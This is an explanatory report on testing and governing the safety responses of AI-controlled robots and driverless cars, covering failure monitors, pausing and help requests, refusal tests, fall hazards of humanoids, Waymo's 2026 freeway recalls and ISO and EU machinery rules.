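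The rule's weak point is $p$, which has to be calibrated. A score is calibrated if the robot goes on to fail in about 20% of the moments when the score gives a 20% chance of failure, and likewise for other percentages. AUROC doesn't test this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but turns a 30% chance into 3%, and the robot would then carry on when it should stop.

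The chance of failure after an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails at the job. The monitor in the earlier example catches 80% of failures. If the robot fails in 5% of rollouts, an alarm means a 30% chance of failure, but if it fails in 1%, the chance is only 7%. With the costs above, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile in the first job but wastes time in the second. A conformal threshold doesn't solve this, because it controls the rate of false alarms, not the chance of failure after an alarm.

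For serious injuries, calibration is practically impossible to check. If an injury counts as 100,000 times worse than a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance of injury exceeds one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below that level would take about 300,000 independent rollouts without an injury, or more than 16 years of testing at 50 a day.

The safety of people therefore can't depend on the policy's estimate of its own reliability. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for separating physical safety from the AI model's decisions. It proposes zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. With these limits in place, the cost rule can govern less serious decisions, such as whether to interrupt a task that may end in a spill.

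### Holding, retrying and resetting

The pause experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared continuing after a mid-task fault with three other responses. In *hold*, the robot paused before going on. In *retry*, it replayed movements recorded in a rollout without the fault. In *reset*, it returned to the pose it had before the fault. The table gives the average success rates over 20 faults.

| Policy | Continue | Hold | Retry | Reset |
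|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| π0.5 | 73.8% | 92.7% | 49.7% | 74.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 61.6% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| FastWAM | 70.1% | 94.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.2% | 98.2% | 49.2% | 74.7% |

With holding still as the response, every policy gained between 18.9 and 28.1 percentage points except OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 15.7. The results for individual faults, some of which are listed below for π0.5, cast doubt on whether holding still is as good a response as those gains suggest.

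| Fault | Continue | Hold | Retry | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 50.4% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.4% |
| Obstacle in the path | 21.1% | 91.3% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Camera moved | 16.3% | 93.1% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| Object lost on the way | 65.3% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
| Robot's joints displaced | 78.3% | 89.4% | 11.9% | 96.3% |

After a hold, π0.5 succeeded about as often as it does without any fault (93.3%), whatever had gone wrong. For ten of the 20 faults, its score was exactly 93.1%, and each of the other four policies also had one score across those ten. Pausing can help a robot wait out a brief loss of its camera image, but it can't remove an obstacle or put a camera back. The most likely explanation is that the fault had disappeared by the time the robot moved again, or had never taken effect. If so, the experiment measured how well policies resume after a pause in a normal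 scene.

That would also explain the result for OpenVLA-OFT. It usually scored 48.8% after a hold, compared with 97.1% in undisturbed rollouts. Its success rate usually fell to 48.1% when the experimenters froze its camera images for a while with no fault present, so an interruption alone seems to make this policy fail more often.

The appendix does not specify what triggered the hold or how long it lasted. The experimenters returned the robot to its pose from before the fault, so they must have known when the fault occurred, and they probably used that knowledge to time the hold. A real robot would have to detect the fault first, and its monitor would miss some faults and sometimes pause the robot needlessly. Testing holds in rollouts without a fault, and holds that end while the fault is still present, would settle most of these doubts.

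In the retry tests, the robot only repeated recorded movements, so the policy didn't look at the scene and try again. This replay works almost perfectly when the fault affects the camera, because it needs no images, but it fails completely when the target has moved. The low averages therefore show that replay is a poor general response, but they don't show that a second attempt by the policy would fail.

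Resetting helped most when the fault had moved the robot. It raised success after a joint displacement for every policy except OpenVLA-OFT. When the scene had changed, resetting returned the robot to its old pose, and it met the same problem again.

### Asking for help

A robot can sometimes ask a person to decide. KnowNo, an influential method for this from 2023, works with robots that use a language model to choose their next step from a few actions described in words. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) credits KnowNo with showing that conformal prediction can reveal when such a planner is uncertain.

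Suppose someone asks for "the soup" and there are two tins of soup on the table. The language model gives a probability of 0.6 to fetching the alphabet soup, 0.3 to the tomato soup and 0.1 to the ketchup. Engineers have already run the model on example requests with known answers and set a probability threshold that the right action meets in, say, 90% of cases. If the threshold is 0.2, both soups meet it, so the robot asks which one to bring. It would have gone ahead without asking if only one action had met the threshold.

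The 90% figure applies only to requests like the examples, and only if the right action was among the options. The method detects ambiguity but not danger. For example, if the only tin on the table is behind a lit candle, the list of options has one entry, and the robot reaches for the tin without asking.

VLAs output long sequences of movements rather than choosing from a short list, and as Karli and colleagues point out, their mistakes often build up gradually instead of appearing as one wrong choice. *INSIGHT* therefore looks for patterns in the model's uncertainty as it produces each action chunk. It uses π0-FAST, which outputs movements as a series of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. For each symbol, the method records four numbers, including the entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible symbols) and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.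 A small second network uses these numbers to determine whether the robot should execute the chunk or ask for help.

Karli and colleagues collected 160 rollouts of a real xArm7 in a toy kitchen, on tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. They recorded another 469 with unfamiliar objects or arrangements, and 500 in LIBERO. They trained one version of the second network on labels from an expert, who marked every step at which the robot's planned movement would not contribute to the task, and another version only on whether each rollout had succeeded. The table compares both with a conformal threshold on entropy alone.

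| Method | Requests per successful rollout | Requests per failed rollout | First request in a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 0.46 | 1.72 | 6.9 |
| Trained on marked steps | 0.71 | 7.06 | 5.6 |
| Trained on outcomes only | 0.12 | 1.57 | 7.9 |

The last column appears to count steps, each consisting of an observation and the chunk that follows. Dividing the number of requests by the share of steps with a request gives about 15 steps per rollout. The network trained on marked steps would therefore first ask for help roughly a third of the way through a failing rollout, and would ask at almost half of all its steps.

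Which version is better depends on how much trouble an interruption causes. In an hour with 60 successful rollouts, an operator would receive about 43 requests from the version trained on marked steps and seven from the one trained on outcomes. Some of the 43 may be reasonable, because a robot can make a bad movement, recover and still succeed. The averages also don't show how many failures passed without a request, since 1.57 requests per failed rollout could mean several in some failures and none in others.

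These figures come from comparing requests with labelled rollouts, so they show when the robot would have asked, but not whether an answer would have rescued the task. They also don't show how the timing of the first request relates to the moment when things went wrong. The expert marked steps by their contribution to the task, so the training doesn't teach the robot to ask about a movement that is useful but dangerous, such as sweeping its hand past a glass on the way to the corn.

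Asking takes time. The delay matters little in both of these methods because the robot asks before it moves, but asking is a poor response to a tin that is already slipping. The robot also needs a safe way to wait for the operator's answer, which might take ten seconds, and a default action in case nobody answers.

### Refusing a dangerous request

Some requests are dangerous even if the robot understands them and could carry them out without a mistake. According to *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025), existing systems often rely too much on the human operator's judgement of whether a request is safe.

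A typical VLA can't refuse a request, because it outputs only movements. Engineers have to add a component that checks requests, or train the policy to stay still when it should refuse. Testers should check the arm's movement as well as any verbal reply, since a language model can output a refusal while the policy keeps moving the arm.

A refusal test needs two figures: the share of dangerous requests that the robot carries out (missed dangers) and the share of safe requests that it turns down (needless refusals). Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a robot refuses 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones. It misses two dangers and needlessly refuses 49 requests, so it responds correctly 94.9% of the time. A robot that never refuses misses all 20 dangers but responds correctly 98% of the time, so a single accuracy figure would rank it above the safer robot.

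A robot can seem cautious when it is only incompetent. A policy that drops a knife before reaching anyone hasn't refused to hand it over dangerously. Nor has a policy that ignores its instructions, as several did in *LIBERO-Plus* and later tests, and fetches the same soup tin whatever the request. Testers can distinguish refusal from failure by pairing each dangerous request with a safe version. In the Gemini Robotics tests, a request to grab a red block was dangerous because a person's hand lay beside it. Repeating the request without the hand would show whether the robot can do the task and whether it also refuses harmless requests. If it grabs the block only when the hand is absent, it has responded to the danger.

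Instead of refusing, the robot could also stay safe by waiting until the person moves their hand, or by asking them to move it. Sheetz and colleagues divide the problem into finding hazards, assessing the risk, reducing it where possible and reporting it to a person. In their approach, a person and a language model build a list of situations and actions for a particular place, while a chatbot challenges it in three stages. The chatbot first goes through what could happen after each action in each situation. It then questions the assumptions behind the actions, for example that a pan is cool before the robot grips it. Finally, it asks broader questions, such as whether there are independent sources on failures in that setting.

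The researchers applied this method to eight settings, from house cleaning to a lunar habitat. For an imaginary team of robots on Mars, they ran ten rounds of questioning and tested the list after each stage in 200 randomised planning tasks. Each of the three stages improved on the one before, and the improvement levelled off at around the sixth round. One of the researchers chose which of the language model's suggestions to adopt, so someone with less experience might do worse. Planning tests like these also don't measure how often a robot would carry out a dangerous request or reject a harmless one.

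The researchers then tested robots with different bodies in a lunar habitat and a household. The differences between these settings are a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of forbidden requests, since opening a door, which is harmless in a kitchen, could be fatal in a pressurised habitat.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the safest response for a robot arm bolted to a table, but not always. If the arm stops while holding a pan of hot soup over someone's lap, the danger remains, and if the stop cuts the power and the gripper opens, the pan falls. A gripper that stays shut may keep crushing a finger. If the arm has trapped a person's wrist, holding still keeps up the pressure, so the robot needs to let go or back away.

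Legged robots have a more basic problem because they need power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the motors of a walking humanoid causes a fall that may be more dangerous than the original hazard. If the robot is modelled as a rigid pole with its mass 0.9 metres above the ground, a 5-degree lean when the motors lose power grows to 30 degrees in about three-quarters of a second. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone 1.7 metres away as it falls, nearly four times the 0.45-metre stopping distance in the first example.

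MIT Technology Review reports that a group studying humanoid standards at the engineering association IEEE identified physical stability as the main safety concern. Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the group wants new methods for testing stability and how robots fall.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the third generation of its humanoid robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. Agility then put a safety computer on the robot, which can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop for when communication fails. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until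 the robot has come to rest without falling.

Agility did not consider this enough to let people work beside the robot, and its deployed Digits operate behind physical barriers. Its next model, Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026 and plans to ship in 2027, is meant to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5 detects people and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

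Sitting down makes sense for a legged robot because a low, stable posture leaves it little distance to fall, but it takes time. If the robot needed two seconds to sit and a person walked towards it at 1.5 m/s, it would have to notice them from at least 3 metres away to finish sitting before they reached it, and from further if its detection was slow. A person who comes round a nearby corner may already be closer than that. Digit 5 can lift up to 50 pounds (about 23 kg), so a test should include sitting down with a full load.

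The response also depends on detecting the person, which Digit 5 does with AI software on an Nvidia computer. If the software misses someone, the response can fail in the way the Oxford Martin School article warns about. Agility seems aware of this risk. It wants standards to require measured performance for AI that serves a safety function, including how well the system detects its own failures, and continued monitoring once robots are in use. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes further layers from another company, FORT Robotics. They include a handheld device that lets a person halt the robot, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. The handheld device doesn't depend on the robot's detection software, but it adds protection only if its user notices the danger in time.

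### What a test should record

A complete test of the response would measure four things:

- **Time to respond**, from the appearance of the hazard (not from the alarm) until the robot is at rest or in its safe posture. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
- **Distance travelled** in that time by the fastest-moving part, at full speed and with the heaviest load.
- **Needless stops**, both as a share of successful rollouts and per hour of work, since an operator experiences them per hour.
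- **State after the stop**: what the robot is holding, how hard it is pressing on anything, whether it would stay upright without power, and whether it can resume the task.

Testers can check the robot's response separately from its hazard detection by triggering the alarm themselves while the robot is reaching, grasping, carrying or pouring. They can then test detection and response together using real hazards, with props in place of people. If the alarm comes in time for 80% of hazards and the robot responds safely to 90% of those alarms, it handles 72% of the hazards safely.

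The table shows how much of this the main accounts in this section report.

| Account | Time to respond | Distance travelled | Needless stops or requests | State after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, hold experiment | No | No | No | No |
| Karli and colleagues | First request only | No | Yes | No |
| Agility Robotics on Digit | No | No | No | Described, not measured |

None of the three gives a stopping distance. Karli and colleagues had no stop to measure, because their robot could only move or ask. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* made its robots stop in a simulator that could have recorded the arm's path and anything it touched, but reports only whether the task eventually succeeded. The missing figures matter most for Digit, because Agility intends people to work near it without a barrier. To decide how far away people should stay, a customer would need to know how long the robot takes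 to stop or sit, how far it moves in the meantime and how often it fails to detect someone.

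## What robots in use have shown, and what standards ask

In November 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled its driving software after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Robustness tests often hide the object a robot has to pick up, but few testers would think of hiding a person whose hand signals override the traffic lights. Records of use are valuable because they contain situations like this.

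A tester can run the same scene with and without a fault, and knows how many rollouts there were. On the road, nobody repeats the scene, some incidents go unreported, and outsiders rarely know how often the cars handled the same situation correctly.

### Cars in closed lanes

Waymo is the best-documented case, partly because US rules require it to report crashes and safety defects. In July 2026 it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, after its cars had repeatedly driven into freeway roadworks. The table also lists the incidents that followed in the autumn.

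| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had updated every car by 29 June |
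| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Waymo included them in a November recall |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California barred the cars from its freeways two days later |

The July report gives two possible causes for the spring incidents. The software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If it gave other hazards too much priority, a test with cones alone could miss the fault, so the tester would need to put cones and another hazard in the same scene. Similarly, some pairs of mild faults in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* caused failures that neither fault caused alone.

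Waymo's update improved the recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. The incidents in the autumn show that this was not enough. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that three cars had entered a closure on US Route 101 despite the corrective action taken after May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next day another car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

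After the DMV's ban took effect on 11 November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The November recall of the freeway software appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and Waymo still had no fix at the end of the month. Waymo told ABC News that the incidents behind the ban had caused no collisions or injuries (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

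These accounts list 24 incidents but give neither the number of closures the cars passed correctly nor a comparable rate for human drivers, who also sometimes drive into roadworks. The record would be alarming if the cars had passed 1,000 closures correctly, but with a million it might be better than that of human drivers. The accounts also don't establish whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in spring.

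### How the crash record can still be good

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

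The closure incidents have little effect on these figures. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the analysis counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anything. Even if all 13 incidents in April and May had caused injuries and Waymo had counted them, its rate would still have been 81% below the human rate. An average over hundreds of millions of miles is too coarse to reveal a fault that appears a few dozen times.

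The cars also run the same software, so they all have its faults. The July report estimates that 100% of the 3,871 recalled cars had the defect. Suppose human drivers wrongly enter one closure in 1,000, each by an independent mistake, and 50 of them pass a given closure in a night. Hardly any road crew would have two drivers wrongly enter its closure in one night. Suppose instead that 50 driverless cars pass, and their software misreads one closure layout in 1,000 but handles the rest perfectly. The average error rate is the same, but a crew working at the misread layout faces all 50 cars. The real incidents were clustered in this way, with 15 of the 24 on three days.

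Clustering also weakens the statistical evidence. Bounds on rare failures assume independent trials, and 50 cars passing the same cones are closer to one trial than to 50. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without an incident, however many cars passed each one.

A single update can at least remove a fault that every car shares, if the update works. In December 2025, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* with NHTSA because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes started moving again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, because most of the recorded violations came after it.

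### How solid is the 82%?

Waymo raises the human injury rate in this comparison because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction 74%. The analysis also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where Waymo drives most, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

Waymo's crash data also pool different versions of the software, which is reasonable for estimating the overall effect on road safety, but a good record with old versions is weak evidence about a new update. The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than with human drivers, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% less frequent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear figure includes cars that ran into the back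 of a Waymo. The total of 271 million miles is still too small to compare death rates.

None of this seems likely to account for a reduction this large. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so others can repeat the calculation. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But the study found a higher crash rate than for human drivers in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, but its figures cover a later period and a different kind of crash, so both results could be right.

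### A kick at an amusement park

The public record on humanoid robots is much thinner. A video that spread in June 2026 shows a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicking a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Xinjiang. The video does not establish why the robot kicked him. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the boy was not seriously injured.

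Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, citing the news agency Yonhap, that the boy leaned in close while the robot was already performing a spinning kick. Lim adds that robots in such shows usually perform programmed moves. If this one did, it probably moved as programmed and the child was in the way. But neither account establishes whether the robot was following a fixed routine, whether it could detect people, or whether an operator could have stopped it. According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers think the robot worked "as intended", but the article itself names no engineer and gives no evidence for this.

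The reported force is also doubtful. Lim gives it as about 100 newtons, while Prada cites a torque of over 100 newton metres at the robot's joints. Force and torque are different quantities, and neither figure determines how hard the foot hit. If 3 kg of foot and lower leg moved at 3 m/s and stopped within 20 milliseconds, the average force would be 450 newtons.

Tests with camera noise or late commands would have been of little use if the robot was replaying a routine without looking. Three other tests would have been relevant:

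- **Distance.** The tester measures how far the feet and hands reach during the whole routine, including any drift across the floor, and keeps the audience further away than that.
- **Sensing.** A child-sized dummy enters the area from every side, including behind the robot and below its line of sight.
- **Stopping.** The tester triggers a stop at each stage of the kick. A robot on one leg may fall if its other leg suddenly freezes, so the test has to record where the whole body ends up.

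A barrier far enough away would probably have prevented the injury without any sensing. That distance also has to allow for falls and broken parts. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's newer H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a show in Hangzhou in October 2026.

Lim also mentions that in March another G1's swinging arm injured a child during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. The two injuries show that crowds need protection from these robots, but they can't be used to estimate an injury rate because the reports don't include the number of shows or how close the audiences stood.

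### What current rules require

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. A company that installs a robot has to assess and reduce the risks of the whole application. The standard therefore treats working safely beside people as a property of the application, and no longer of a "collaborative robot". The 2025 edition also states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and adds cybersecurity.

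ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, offers two main ways to let people near a moving robot. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before contact. With power and force limiting, contact is allowed but must not cause too much pain. The 2025 edition incorporated detailed guidance on this second method from ISO/TS 15066, which gives limits for each part of the body. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 newtons for a brief impact. For the abdomen, the limits are 110 and 220 newtons.

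A simple model of the body as a mass on a spring turns a force limit into a speed limit:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness of the body part and $m_H$ its effective mass. The robot's effective mass $m_R$ is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. For the chest, the guidance uses 25,000 newtons per metre and 40 kg. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load may move at up to 0.60 m/s where it could strike someone's chest. With a 6 kg load, the limit falls to 0.52 m/s.

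These limits apply to adult workers, so a kick that stayed below 220 newtons would not necessarily be safe for a child. ISO 10218 also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, such as a robot in an amusement park show or one that cooks in someone's home.

ISO is working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need power to stay upright. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs or wheels. Like ISO 10218, it is limited to industrial use, so it would not cover robots in public shows or homes.

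The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies more widely, to most machines sold in the EU, including those for homes. It replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and operates with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year so that authorities can request it. Such data could resolve the questions that remain about the kick in Xinjiang, though the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish it.

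An independent body must assess a safety function before sale if the function relies on self-evolving machine learning. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale, as most current policies do. A humanoid that uses a trained network to detect people might therefore need this assessment or not, depending on how authorities interpret the term.

Neither the regulation nor ISO 10218 sets a minimum success rate under sensor noise, delay or unfamiliar conditions. A policy could fail every test in LIBERO-MOR and still run on a compliant robot, as long as other parts of the system keep people safe.

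### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

Robots are usually designed so that basic physical safety does not depend on the policy's reliability. A separate safety controller reads its own sensors, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to anyone nearby, and checks the robot's speed, position and force. If the robot exceeds a limit, the controller slows or stops it, whatever the policy has commanded.

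One argument for this is that engineers can verify a simple system to a level that nobody could demonstrate for a learned policy. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required "performance level d" for safety functions, and this level remains common. It allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the protection from working when needed. Showing this for a policy by testing alone would require running a single robot for about 340 years without such a failure. For a safety controller, engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of its parts, and add a second channel so that one broken part doesn't disable the protection.

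Keeping the safety controller separate from the policy means it can start braking sooner, without waiting for the policy to finish an action chunk. The same protection works when a camera image is blurred, a command arrives late or the scene is new to the policy. It therefore doesn't need a new proof after every policy update, as long as the robot's body, load and workplace stay within the original limits.

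The performance level describes only how reliably the safety function works, not whether its designers chose the right function. A scanner that works perfectly at ankle height won't detect a child leaning over a barrier. In a balancing robot, the safety system is no longer simple because it also includes the software that keeps the robot upright.

### When slow and gentle is still dangerous

Speed and force limits protect people much better from the robot's own body than from what it holds. A knife pressed with 10 newtons, far below the force limit for the chest, can cut someone badly. ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure, and a risk assessment under ISO 10218 has to include the tool and the workpiece, so a factory must account for a blade. But a factory usually knows in advance which tool the arm will use, while a household robot with a VLA might pick up a sponge and then a knife. In the RedVLA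 tests, a real arm picked up a knife lying on its target object, which it could have done within any ordinary speed limit.

Other harmful actions involve no contact with a person. A robot can put a plastic bowl on a hot stove, mix two cleaning products or give someone the wrong medicine while moving at a few centimetres per second. Preventing these harms requires information about the objects and what happens to them, which a simple safety controller doesn't have.

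A Waymo car that enters a closed lane may have nothing directly in front of it, so a brake that responds only to obstacles would not act. Recognising a hazard isn't enough either, since Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Engineers can still impose some limits from outside by restricting where a robot goes and what it handles. Waymo did this when it took freeways off its cars' routes, which protects road crews even if the software can't recognise a cone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that use the same idea. During a public-safety incident, an area can become off limits to driverless cars, so those inside must leave and no others may enter. At home, the equivalent might be a locked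 knife drawer or a stove the robot cannot switch on.

Such restrictions make robots less useful, since a kitchen robot that may not touch knives can't chop vegetables. If its owner allows it to use a knife, the remaining protection depends on whether the policy handles the knife properly, including when the camera image is blurred or someone reaches across the board. Tests of noise, delay and unfamiliar scenes are then directly relevant to safety, if they record where the blade goes.
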